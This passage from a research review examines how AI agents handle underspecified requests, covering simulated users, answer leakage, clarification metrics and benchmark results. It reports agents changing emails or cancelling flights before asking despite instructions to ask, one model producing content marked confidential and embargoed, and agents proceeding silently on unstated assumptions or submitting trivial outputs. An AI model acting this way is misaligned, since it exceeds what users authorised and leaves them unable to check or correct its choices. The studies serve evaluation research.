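Pu and colleagues provide a tool called ask_user, which the agent can use repeatedly and at any point in the task. The model that answers receives the original request, the edited request and a list of the removed details. Using the tool is therefore closer to messaging a colleague, except that the model always replies and always has the original request to refer to.

Agents also ask sensible questions that the tester didn't foresee. Suppose an agent working on the two-store request asks whether to leave out cancelled orders. The tester removed only the dates, and the original request doesn't mention cancellations. Designers have handled such questions in several ways:

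- Pu and colleagues' general rule is to tell the agent to use its best judgement. In their tool-use tasks, the simulated user instead says that it isn't sure or can't remember.
- BIRD-Interact, a test in which agents write database queries and can question a simulated user, uses a two-step rule. As Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe it, the program first decides whether the task's specification contains an answer. If it does, the program writes a reply from the relevant part. The agent can therefore get an answer about cancelled orders even if nobody listed them as an ambiguity.
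- Dutta and colleagues give the simulated user the code that produced the expected answer, but not the answer itself. If the code drops rows with missing values, the simulated user can tell the agent to drop them.
- Pranav M R and colleagues have the simulated user state no preference when its description of the goal doesn't cover the point.

The solution code covers the most questions, but using it treats every choice in the code as the user's preference. Someone curious about low-budget horror films may never have thought about how to handle missing values. "No preference" is usually a more realistic reply, provided the scorer then accepts any reasonable choice.

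### How a simulated user gives away the answer

Suppose the manager means total gross sales from February to April, but the request doesn't specify the type of sales or which months the quarter covers. The agent asks, "Do you use calendar quarters?" A fair reply is "No, last quarter was February to April." If the simulated user adds "and I mean gross sales", the reply also fills a second gap that the agent may not have noticed.

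Ghoroghchian and colleagues call this *leakage*, when a simulated user reveals more than a real user would. They divide the simulated user into a *matcher*, which decides which ambiguities a question addresses, and a *responder*, which writes the reply. The matcher leaks if it counts a question like "Anything else I should know?" as addressing an ambiguity. The responder leaks if its reply goes beyond the ambiguities the matcher selected.

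One test of the matcher gives the questioning model a request from a different task, so its questions should earn hardly any credit. On one dataset, these misdirected questions still earned credit for 9.9% of the ambiguities when Qwen3-14B played the user, and for 70.9% when Gemma-3-27B did. In the ordinary test on that dataset, the agent's success rate was 57.7% with Qwen and 69.3% with Gemma. The experiment doesn't isolate how much of that difference came from leakage, but it shows that two agents' scores are comparable only if the same model played the user for both.

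Leakage also depends on what the responder can read. Letting it see the correct database query raised the success attributable to leakage by up to 10.4 percentage points, although one of the five datasets showed no detectable change. Dutta and colleagues' design carries this risk because the simulated user reads the solution code. They reduce it by having the program first classify each of the agent's messages as an answer, a clarification or a confirmation. If the agent gives a wrong final answer, the conversation ends without the simulated user correcting it.

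A simulated user doesn't always follow the rules in its prompt. Pranav M R and colleagues told theirs to give one detail at a time and to deflect open-ended questions, then had another model check 667 of its answers to one assistant. Of these answers, 31% gave two or more hidden details. The simulated user volunteered only 1% of the details, but it gave 81% in reply to questions about a general topic rather than the specific detail. The researchers conclude that the assistant got its information mostly by asking. That is fair, though an assistant could still learn that broad questions get more information than precise ones.

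A simulated user can reveal a preference before a real user would have formed it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person who was setting up a voice assistant. The person accepted a Colombian voice and asked for a Mexican one only after having problems with it. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice in its first exchange about voices.

### How people answer

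Tang and colleagues compared a simulated user with real people. In 22 of Ask2Decide's planning tasks, 19 people played the operator, answering the agent's questions and accepting or rejecting its plans. They completed 79 sessions and wrote 321 replies. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. The figure was 7% when a language model played the operator with a simple prompt.

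Although the model was more helpful in some ways, the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out more often with the model (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9%). This may be partly because people revealed slightly more facts per reply (1.36 on average, against 1.24). After revisions, slightly fewer plans were impossible with the model (6.1%) than with people (7.6%).

The participants weren't dispatchers or nursing managers. They read the facts from notes, and the software could show them whether each plan would work. A real manager might not notice that a plan was wrong, let alone explain why. So the 43% comes from people role-playing with one agent, and the rate in real workplaces could be higher or lower.

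Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator. Code chooses the type of reaction, such as rejecting a plan without explanation, at rates taken from the human replies. One model call then selects the facts that the question covers, and another writes the reply. This operator withheld the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans. But its reaction rates came from nine of the 19 people, and the comparison included those nine, so part of the match comes from reusing the same data.

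Tang and colleagues base their main score on the agent's first plan, before any feedback, because a rejection tells the agent that something is missing. One model asked only 0.6 questions per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. Scoring only the final plan would have hidden how few questions the model asked.

Simulated users can also misjudge what people would accept. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a simulated user and human judges agreed on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases (81%). But the judges were satisfied in 74 cases, so accepting every answer would have matched their judgments more often. The simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 answers that the judges rejected. In *TellOnce* (2026), a simulated user was good at predicting when five AI researchers would correct a coding agent,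 but its corrections contained the researcher's actual preference only 67% of the time.

### Measuring whether the agent asks well

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Question rate on ambiguous tasks | Ambiguous tasks on which the agent asks ÷ all ambiguous tasks |
| Question rate on clear tasks | Clear tasks on which the agent asks ÷ all clear tasks |
| Recall | Gaps that the agent's questions cover ÷ all gaps in the request |
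| Precision | Questions that cover a new gap ÷ all questions |
| Gain per question | Score recovered by asking ÷ number of questions |
| Action before question | Runs in which the agent acts on a guess before asking ÷ runs with a question |
| Ask, Assume or Unaware | A label for each ambiguous run: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or does neither |

Suppose a tester gives an agent 50 ambiguous tasks and their 50 clear versions:

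| | Asks | Doesn't ask | Question rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tasks | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Clear tasks | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The second row shows that the agent also asks on most clear tasks, which makes the 90% less impressive. An agent that asked every time would score 100% on ambiguous tasks without recognising any ambiguity.

Combining the two rates loses information. This agent makes the right decision on 45 + 20 = 65 of the 100 tasks. Stoisser and colleagues use a more careful combination. If *a* is the question rate on ambiguous tasks and *c* the rate on clear ones, their calibration score is

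2*a*(1 − *c*) / (*a* + 1 − *c*)

An agent that always asks or never asks scores 0, and a perfect agent scores 1. The agent in the table scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.55. A second agent asks less often, on 20 of the ambiguous tasks and 5 of the clear ones. It also makes 65 right decisions, and its calibration score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 1.3, again about 0.55. But the first agent interrupts the user needlessly on 30 clear tasks, while the second fails to ask on 30 ambiguous ones.

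Which agent is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often real requests are ambiguous. If 100 of a team's next 1,000 requests are ambiguous and the rates stay the same, the first agent asks 630 questions, 540 of them needless. The second asks 130, 90 of them needless, but misses 60 ambiguous requests. Most teams would choose the second for reports that someone will check anyway, but they might well accept the first for payments.

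Question rates also don't show whether the agent asked about the right thing. Stoisser and colleagues count any question, even one the oracle refuses to answer. Recall and precision, as Ghoroghchian and colleagues define them, measure this. Suppose the store request doesn't specify the type of sales, the quarter, or whether to use totals or averages. The agent asks which quarter the manager means, whether that quarter is fiscal, whether to draw a chart, and whether to use gross or net sales. Its questions cover two of the three gaps, so recall is 67%. Only two of the four questions cover a new gap, so precision is 50%.

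A simulated user can inflate recall by volunteering facts the agent didn't ask about, so Tang and colleagues report the facts it disclosed separately from those the agent asked about. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol had learned 52% of the facts that mattered but had asked about only 39%.

Gain per question depends on how the questions are counted. Pu and colleagues divide the gain in percentage points by the total number of questions in all runs. In one case, a gain of 23.3 points from 186 questions gives 0.13. If they had run each task six times instead of three, the number of questions would have roughly doubled and the gain would have stayed about the same, so the result would have halved. Dividing by the average number of questions per run avoids this. The average here is 186 questions ÷ 300 runs = 0.62, which gives 23.3 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 38 points for each question per run.

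Gain per question also favors agents that rarely ask. On the simulated office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points in total. GPT-5.2 asked far more questions and gained 6.5 points. Testers should report total gain alongside gain per question.

Whether the agent asks before it acts matters most when it can change something. An agent that deletes files and then asks which ones the user wanted to keep would still score perfectly on how often it asks. Pu and colleagues have a model judge whether the agent began critical actions before asking, and whether it asked too late to use the answer. They check for early action only on tasks with several critical details missing, so the check doesn't cover an agent that acts too soon when only one is missing. For actions such as payments, deletions and sent messages, a program can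 compare the logged times of the question and the action without a judge. Looking up data before asking shouldn't count against the agent, since the data may answer the question.

The Ask, Assume and Unaware labels also work in tests where the agent has nobody to ask, but the border between Assume and Unaware isn't always clear. An agent that answers "South had the highest gross sales from February to April" names its reading but doesn't mention any other. Stoisser and colleagues place such answers in a separate category from those that invite the user to change the assumption. When they hid the target, 4% of GPT-5.4's answers invited a correction and another 65% named the choice without doing so. The share labelled Assume is therefore 4% or 69%, depending on whether named choices count. It makes sense to count a named choice as Assume if a user could recognise from it that the agent had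 misread them. "I predicted val_1" would fail that test for anyone who doesn't know what the column contains.

An agent labelled Unaware may still have noticed the gap, so Stoisser and colleagues label its working trace separately from its answer.

### How far to trust a model judge

Some of these labels require judgement, which testers often leave to another model. When Stoisser and colleagues hid the metric, they used a model to label which metric the agent had pursued in each run, based on the run's code, logs and predictions. They called this judge five times and took the majority label. The five calls agreed well (κ = 0.78), but all came from the same model, which could make the same mistake each time. A judge from another company provided a more useful check. It agreed with the first at κ = 0.74 and changed the reported rates by up to 4 percentage points, so smaller differences between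 agents mean little. A human reviewer corrected 5.9% of the labels, but had seen the judge's decision first.

A judge can also apply a questionable rule consistently. Pu and colleagues' judge found fault with GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the runs where the model asked any. The most common fault was putting several questions in one message, though a busy manager might prefer that to being interrupted several times.

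Code can replace the judge for many questions about data. In the two-store example, an answer of $115,000 for one store and $90,000 for the other can only come from total gross sales for February to April, so a program can tell from the figures which interpretation the agent chose. If a judge is needed, people should label a sample of runs without seeing the judge's labels, and the sample should include enough of the rare cases, such as runs where the agent states its assumptions.

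### When the right answer is a lucky guess

An agent can skip a question, guess and still be right. Li and colleagues therefore count a *grounded success* only if the result is correct and the agent asked about every ambiguity that the annotators had listed. A correct result that leaves one out is an *ungrounded success*, and a wrong result that leaves one out is a *silent failure*. They ran an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 requests from BIRD-Interact, and kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had all the answers:

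| | Asked about every ambiguity | Left at least one out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Wrong | 8.7% | 17.0% |

The agent was correct 74.3% of the time, but more than half of those successes rested on something it hadn't checked with the user.

Not all of these correct answers were luck, though. When the agent left an ambiguity out, it was still right in 40.4 ÷ 57.4 ≈ 70% of cases, compared with 33.9 ÷ 42.6 ≈ 80% when it asked about everything. If each omission were a coin toss, the 70% figure should be 50% at most. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different requests, but it suggests that many of the listed ambiguities had an obvious default, or that the other reading gave the same result on that database. Stating an assumption also earns no credit under the definition, even if it is sensible and the user could easily correct it.

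Building a version of each test case for each intended reading shows whether a correct answer came from luck or from a good default. If the agent keeps the same reading across versions when the request and the data support the other one equally well, it was guessing. If people who know the business agree that only one reading is natural, the annotators should remove that ambiguity from the list.

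## How often agents proceed without stating their assumptions

Agents that receive an underspecified request usually proceed with one reading and seldom tell the user that there were others. How often they do this depends on the model, the kind of gap and the wording of the prompt. Most of the models in the studies below date from late 2025 or the first half of 2026. *EgoUseBench* tested some of the newest, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all from autumn 2026.

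### Predicting the wrong column

Stoisser and colleagues ran five agents on the 51 tasks in which a decoy column hid the true target, first with nobody to ask and then with one question to a program that knew the answer. A model then checked the first set of runs to see whether the agent mentioned the gap in its working trace or final answer.

| Model | Wrong target, nobody to ask | Wrong target, one question allowed | Trace mentions the gap, even vaguely | Answer names the choice only | Answer invites a correction |
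|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 88% | 56% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 89% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 52% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 46% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 58% | 65% | 4% |

With nobody to ask, the agents averaged 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 when they chose the right target column and 0.13 to 0.17 when they chose the wrong one.

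In runs that didn't crash or time out, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right column only about 30% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing at random. A fixed habit could explain part of this, since an agent that always chose "val_2" would be right in only 39% of the tasks. If so, the error rates partly reflect whether an agent's habit happened to match the way the columns were named.

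Every agent did better when it could ask a question, but some questions were wasted. GPT-5.4 asked a question on 94% of the ambiguous tasks when its prompt allowed one, yet it still predicted the wrong column in 24%. The program that answered questions named the target only if the agent explicitly asked for it.

### Missing metrics and trivial submissions

In the 61 tasks that hid the evaluation metric instead, agents failed in two ways. Some built a proper model for the wrong objective and, for instance, submitted yes/no labels when the scorer required probabilities. Others did almost no modeling work and submitted a copied baseline or the same value for every row.

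| Model | Wrong objective, nobody to ask | Wrong objective, one question allowed | Trivial submission, nobody to ask | Trivial submission, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 0% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 3% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 13% | 0% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 21% | 5% |

Stoisser and colleagues report silent failure in 16% to 62% of runs, counting both work on the wrong objective and trivial submissions. That range probably overstates the effect of the missing metric. Letting agents ask questions almost eliminated work on the wrong objective, but the number of trivial submissions stayed about the same for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of those submissions therefore had some other cause, such as the difficulty of the task. For the other four models, the missing metric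 clearly caused the failure in only about 5% to 13% of runs.

None of the final answers invited the user to change the metric. In 18% of its answers, GPT-5.4 named the metric it had used, and the other models never did.

### Permissive and conservative prompts

Stoisser and colleagues then varied the instructions about asking questions. A permissive prompt told the agent that it could ask one question or write "NONE". A conservative prompt added that the agent should ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the prompt and data, and that needless questions carried a penalty. Each cell below gives the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked a question, followed by the share of clear tasks on which it did.

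| Model | Hidden target, permissive | Hidden target, conservative | Hidden metric, permissive | Hidden metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
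| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

The permissive prompt led agents to ask questions on almost every task, including tasks that needed none. In the target tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. In the metric tasks, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's needless questions were outside what the program could answer, such as requests for modelling advice.

The conservative prompt cut needless questions to 8% or less, but most agents then stopped asking about the missing metric. They picked a default and went ahead, and rarely asked about the wrong thing. They were partly following instructions, since they had been warned of a penalty for asking and could reasonably decide that a task with no stated metric was solvable with a standard one.

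Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt was well calibrated on both kinds of gap. That conclusion is strict, since many teams would be content with how Gemini 3.1 Pro did under the conservative prompt. The model asked for clarification on 94% and 70% of the ambiguous tasks and on none of the clear ones.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

An agent that writes research reports can drift from what the user wanted without the report looking wrong. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested three such agents on questions from three benchmarks, after removing scope, terminology or preferences from the questions. Two were DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, fairly small models trained for research, and the third was GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu.

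Removing all these details lowered the answers' scores against the original questions by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Removing only scope or terminology also lowered most scores, while removing only preferences usually had less effect.

The citations were mediocre at best for complete questions, and they didn't get noticeably worse for vague ones. The share of DR Tulu's cited documents that supported its claims was 50.5% for complete questions and 50.9% for the vaguest ones. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, which could easily be chance. These results seem to support the paper's conclusion that vague questions don't cause more hallucination in cited claims.

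One original question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, but a reader who checked the references would have found nothing wrong.

These are the shares of Ask, Assume and Unaware responses to the questions with every detail removed:

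| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
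| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Overall, "unaware" was the most common label for all three agents. GPT-5.4 mini assigned the labels, which closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses (κ = 0.92).

"Unaware" can be a harsh word, though, because some of these runs show an agent answering the question it received. "What are the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid?" is a good general question, and an agent that answers it has arguably missed nothing.

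The agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. More of their search terms had no visible source in the user's question, earlier searches or retrieved documents, which the paper interprets as a sign that agents fell back on what they had learned in training. This increase is partly because a question with fewer details has fewer words for the agent to reuse.

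### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

For three of the four kinds of edit, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it seemed unaware of the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* suggests that agents recognise the harder gaps, which is a more plausible explanation than that stating assumptions lowers quality. If a missing detail is easy to guess, the agent fills it in without comment and usually gets it right. If the agent states an assumption, the question was probably more open, so the assumption was more likely to be wrong.

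The experiment can't confirm this, because the agents chose when to state an assumption. The comparison also pools benchmarks where agents stated assumptions at very different rates. A fairer test would give the same agent the same vague questions twice, with and without an instruction to state its assumptions, and compare the scores.

Even then, the scores would give no credit for the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can correct it.

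### Changing things before asking

An agent that works with email may have sent the wrong message by the time the user notices, whereas a wrong report can be rewritten. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, including 45 with ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject.

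Every model's system prompt included an instruction to ask a question "instead of guessing" if the request was ambiguous. In 192 of the 495 runs on these tasks (38.8%), the agent still changed something before it asked. In 281 runs (56.8%) it changed nothing and asked a question that distinguished between the candidates. In the other 22 it did neither.

Gemini 3.1 Pro acted too soon least often, in 20% of its runs, followed by GPT-5.4 at 27% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 31%. Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 60% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 62%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also asked needlessly on 17.3% of the clear tasks, the highest rate of any model. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of needless questions, at 2.6%, but acted too soon in 40% of its ambiguous runs.

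Agents acted too soon in 10.6% of runs when the item stood alone, but in 76.1% when it belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a series of meetings. The paper suggests that standalone candidates are easier to tell apart. The 45 ambiguous tasks come from only 11 templates, so a single odd template could shift these figures considerably.

The benchmark counts any change as a violation, even a saved draft that nobody will see. If only changes visible to people outside the workspace count, such as sent emails, the rate on ambiguous tasks falls to 27.3%. Three people also judged a sample that included 13 tasks the benchmark treats as ambiguous, and a majority agreed that the agent needed to ask in only 10 of them.

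Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, found no sign that agents take more care when their actions change something. They gave 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. On the tasks where agents should have refused or asked, they did so in 63% of responses when the work would have changed data and in 62% when it only required a report.

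In one task, agents had to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

### Agents that could have asked

*EgoUseBench* gives the clearest recent evidence that agents rarely ask for clarification even when they easily could. The agent operates shopping, video and map websites while watching video from a camera worn by the user. In 28 of the tasks, the user's words could refer to several things in view. The agent could ask a question as one of its actions and would get a truthful reply that made clear which one the user meant.

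Six models each attempted all 28 tasks and asked for clarification in three of the 168 runs. GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro each asked once, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and qwen3.5-27b never did. When the agents could watch the whole recording before starting, they asked in four of 168 runs.

Terra nevertheless completed 23 of the 28 tasks. Reviewers checked the 78 successful runs by the four best models overall and found that in 69 of them the agent chose an object while at least two still fitted the request. Guessing between two objects would succeed about 14 times in 28, so either Terra used cues that the reviewers considered insufficient or the intended object was often the obvious one. When the request named the object in words, Terra completed all 28 tasks. That version also removed the need to recognise things in video, so not all of the improvement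 comes from resolving the ambiguity.

The newest models do sometimes ask. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, where the records were plainly incomplete and an operator was waiting, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 39% of the facts that mattered.

The more gaps an agent fills by guessing, the less likely its final answer is to be right. An agent that guesses correctly 80% of the time at each of three points would get all three right only about 51% of the time (0.8³). The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, in which researchers at Tencent Hunyuan and Tsinghua University gave 11 models 211 research tasks containing 463 ambiguous points. At each stage the agent could search, ask a simulated user or answer. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of the stages right but only 39.8% of the final answers, and the best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, reached 43.1%.

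The study also compared what agents did at the ambiguous points:

| Behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Search, then ask | 93.4% |
| Guess without asking | 56.5% |
| Search repeatedly, then guess | 51.9% |

The researchers infer that an agent that keeps searching has already noticed the ambiguity but doesn't ask about it. They may be right, but harder points would also lead to more searching and more wrong guesses. The success rate after asking is high partly because the simulated user gives the agent a clue.

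### Do agents notice the gap?

In Stoisser and colleagues' tests, how often silent agents had noticed the gap depended on what was missing. When the target was hidden, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the problem in nearly nine traces out of ten, so they mostly noticed it and proceeded anyway. When the metric was missing, Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it in 9% of its traces and the other four models never did. An agent that sees two columns named "val_1" and "val_2" can tell that it has to choose between them, but nothing in the instructions shows that a sentence about scoring is missing.

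Similarly, agents in DiscoBench detected factual errors in a request most easily, because their searches turned up contradictions. They had more trouble when a word like "best" left several possible criteria for a ranking, because each criterion leads to a sensible result.

A model that doesn't mention a gap in its trace may still be able to recognise it when prompted to look. Gemini 3.1 Pro never mentioned the missing metric when it had nobody to ask. Under the conservative prompt, which made it consider whether anything was missing, it asked a question on 70% of the same tasks and on none of the clear ones.

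Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared recognition and behaviour directly. They took 1,000 general-knowledge questions from a dataset called AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because there are several films. Ten models first answered the questions. In a separate test, the same models received a definition of ambiguity and had to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Another model then checked which of the original answers included a clarifying question. The results for six of the ten were:

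| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it. GPT-4.1 called three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only about three in a thousand. However, the second column shows that much of this apparent recognition was a tendency to call any question ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones. If GPT-4.1 had acted on its judgments, it would have queried half of the clear questions too.

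The models are also old, and the study tested single answers, not agents. One result is still relevant to agents, because they usually have access to documents. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked for clarification even less often, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate falling from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages made the questions easier to answer but didn't show which film the user meant.

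Liu and colleagues tested newer models on cases where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, such as a failed tool or two records that disagreed. In 74% of the runs where the agent should have stopped but didn't, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output. This suggests that the agents failed to act on the warning, although they may not have registered it. Individual traces are stronger evidence that an agent can register a warning and still continue. In one, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, and then produced the protected content.

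### Is there nobody to ask, or does the prompt discourage it?

One possible reason why agents don't ask is that they have no way to. That is true of the runs in which Stoisser and colleagues' agents had nobody to ask, but those agents could still have flagged the choice in their final answers, and they almost never did. In other tests, agents could ask and the rate varied enormously:

| Test | What the prompt says about asking | Share of ambiguous runs with a question |
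|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie, without passages | Answer the question directly | 0.2–4.9% |
| *EgoUseBench*, live video | Asking is one of the available actions | 0–4% |
| *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, all details removed | Nothing | 0.2–18% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Ask instead of guessing | 57% |
| Stoisser and colleagues, conservative | Ask only if necessary | 0–96% |
| Stoisser and colleagues, permissive | Ask one question or write "NONE" | 79–100% |

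Only the last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the prompt, because they come from the same models on the same tasks, while models and tasks otherwise differ from row to row. Between those two rows, GPT-5.4 went from asking about every missing metric to asking about none. The permissive prompt also made asking a separate step, which the agent had to complete before it could build a model. In *EgoUseBench*, by contrast, each question used up one of a limited number of actions, and the agent could always do something else that looked more like progress.

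A prompt can get agents to ask more questions without making them much better at the task. In DiscoBench, a warning to watch for ambiguity raised the average detection score, which combines precision and recall, from 45.3 to 64.9. The share of tasks completed correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, and for Claude Opus 4.7 it fell slightly. Asking useful questions is also a separate skill from asking often. Without the warning, Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but nearly 90% of them moved the search forward.

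Stricter instructions help most where the agent can do damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* told three models to stop and ask before they contacted anyone outside the workspace or changed an item that the user hadn't named. On a set of 115 tasks, 45 of them ambiguous, the share of runs with an unauthorised change fell sharply:

| Model | Unauthorised changes, before | Unauthorised changes, after | Goals met, before | Goals met, after |
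|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The drop in goals met probably overstates how much the instruction would hurt performance in an office. An agent that stopped to confirm a good email never got to send it, because the benchmark doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation, in which a real user could have approved it.

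### Do rewards teach models to answer?

Su and Cardie attribute the problem to training. Developers reward models for responses that people rate as helpful, and if raters prefer an answer over a clarifying question, models learn not to express uncertainty. This is plausible and would explain why models ask so few questions by default. But Su and Cardie haven't tested it, because they didn't train any models with different rewards.

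The other results narrow this explanation. A change of prompt can take the same model from asking no questions to asking one on every task, so training has set a default without removing the ability to ask. A preference for answers also doesn't explain why agents leave out their assumptions, because an agent can state an assumption and still give a complete answer. Few raters would object to an answer that included "I took val_1 as the target; tell me if you meant val_2."

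The way developers score agents may better explain that omission. If an agent is trained on tasks with an automatic scorer that checks only the finished predictions or the final state of a website, stating its assumptions does not raise its score. None of these studies tests this idea either. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model on the same ambiguous tasks and rewarding only one of them for disclosing its assumptions.

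## How well agents infer what the user meant

An agent that proceeds without asking can still do what the user meant. It may know the convention, such as that "revenue" with no qualifier means the whole company's revenue. It may find evidence in its surroundings, such as a reporting guide that defines the company's quarters. Or it may guess correctly. A test score usually combines all three and depends heavily on how much evidence the test's designers left for the agent to find.

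### When one or two details are missing

Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks in MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. With complete instructions, the five models they tested solved 87% to 100% of the tasks. The table shows the models' results when one or two details were missing, with and without a simulated user they could question.

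| Model | Complete | One missing, can't ask | One missing, can ask | Two missing, can't ask | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

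Letting models ask the simulated user questions raised their success rates by 11 to 32 percentage points when one detail was missing and by 27 to 42 points when two were missing. No model matched its score on the tasks with no details missing, although the simulated user had access to every missing detail.

These rates don't estimate how often an agent can infer a missing detail in ordinary work, because Pu and colleagues chose the mix of tasks. Half of the 100 variants were outcome-critical, meaning that agents in trial runs had always failed without the detail, so this mix nearly guaranteed a success rate near 50%. Counting the best of three runs also lets lucky guesses raise the rates, since an agent choosing at random between two readings would be right at least once 87.5% of the time.

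The kind of detail that is missing seems to matter more than the number of missing details. When the models couldn't ask questions, they solved 75% to 92% of variants that lacked context, such as who should receive a report, though these figures come from only about a dozen variants. They solved only 31% to 37% of variants that lacked a constraint, a category that includes most metric, temporal and aggregation gaps. When GPT-5.2 could ask, its success on missing constraints rose from 33% to 78%. Constraints are plausibly harder to infer because an agent can often use a tool to find out which team exists, but not which threshold the user had in mind.

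The models also differed in how often they asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs, both Claude models in 73%, Gemini 3 Pro in 63% and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points overall, so many of GPT-5.2's extra questions probably achieved little.

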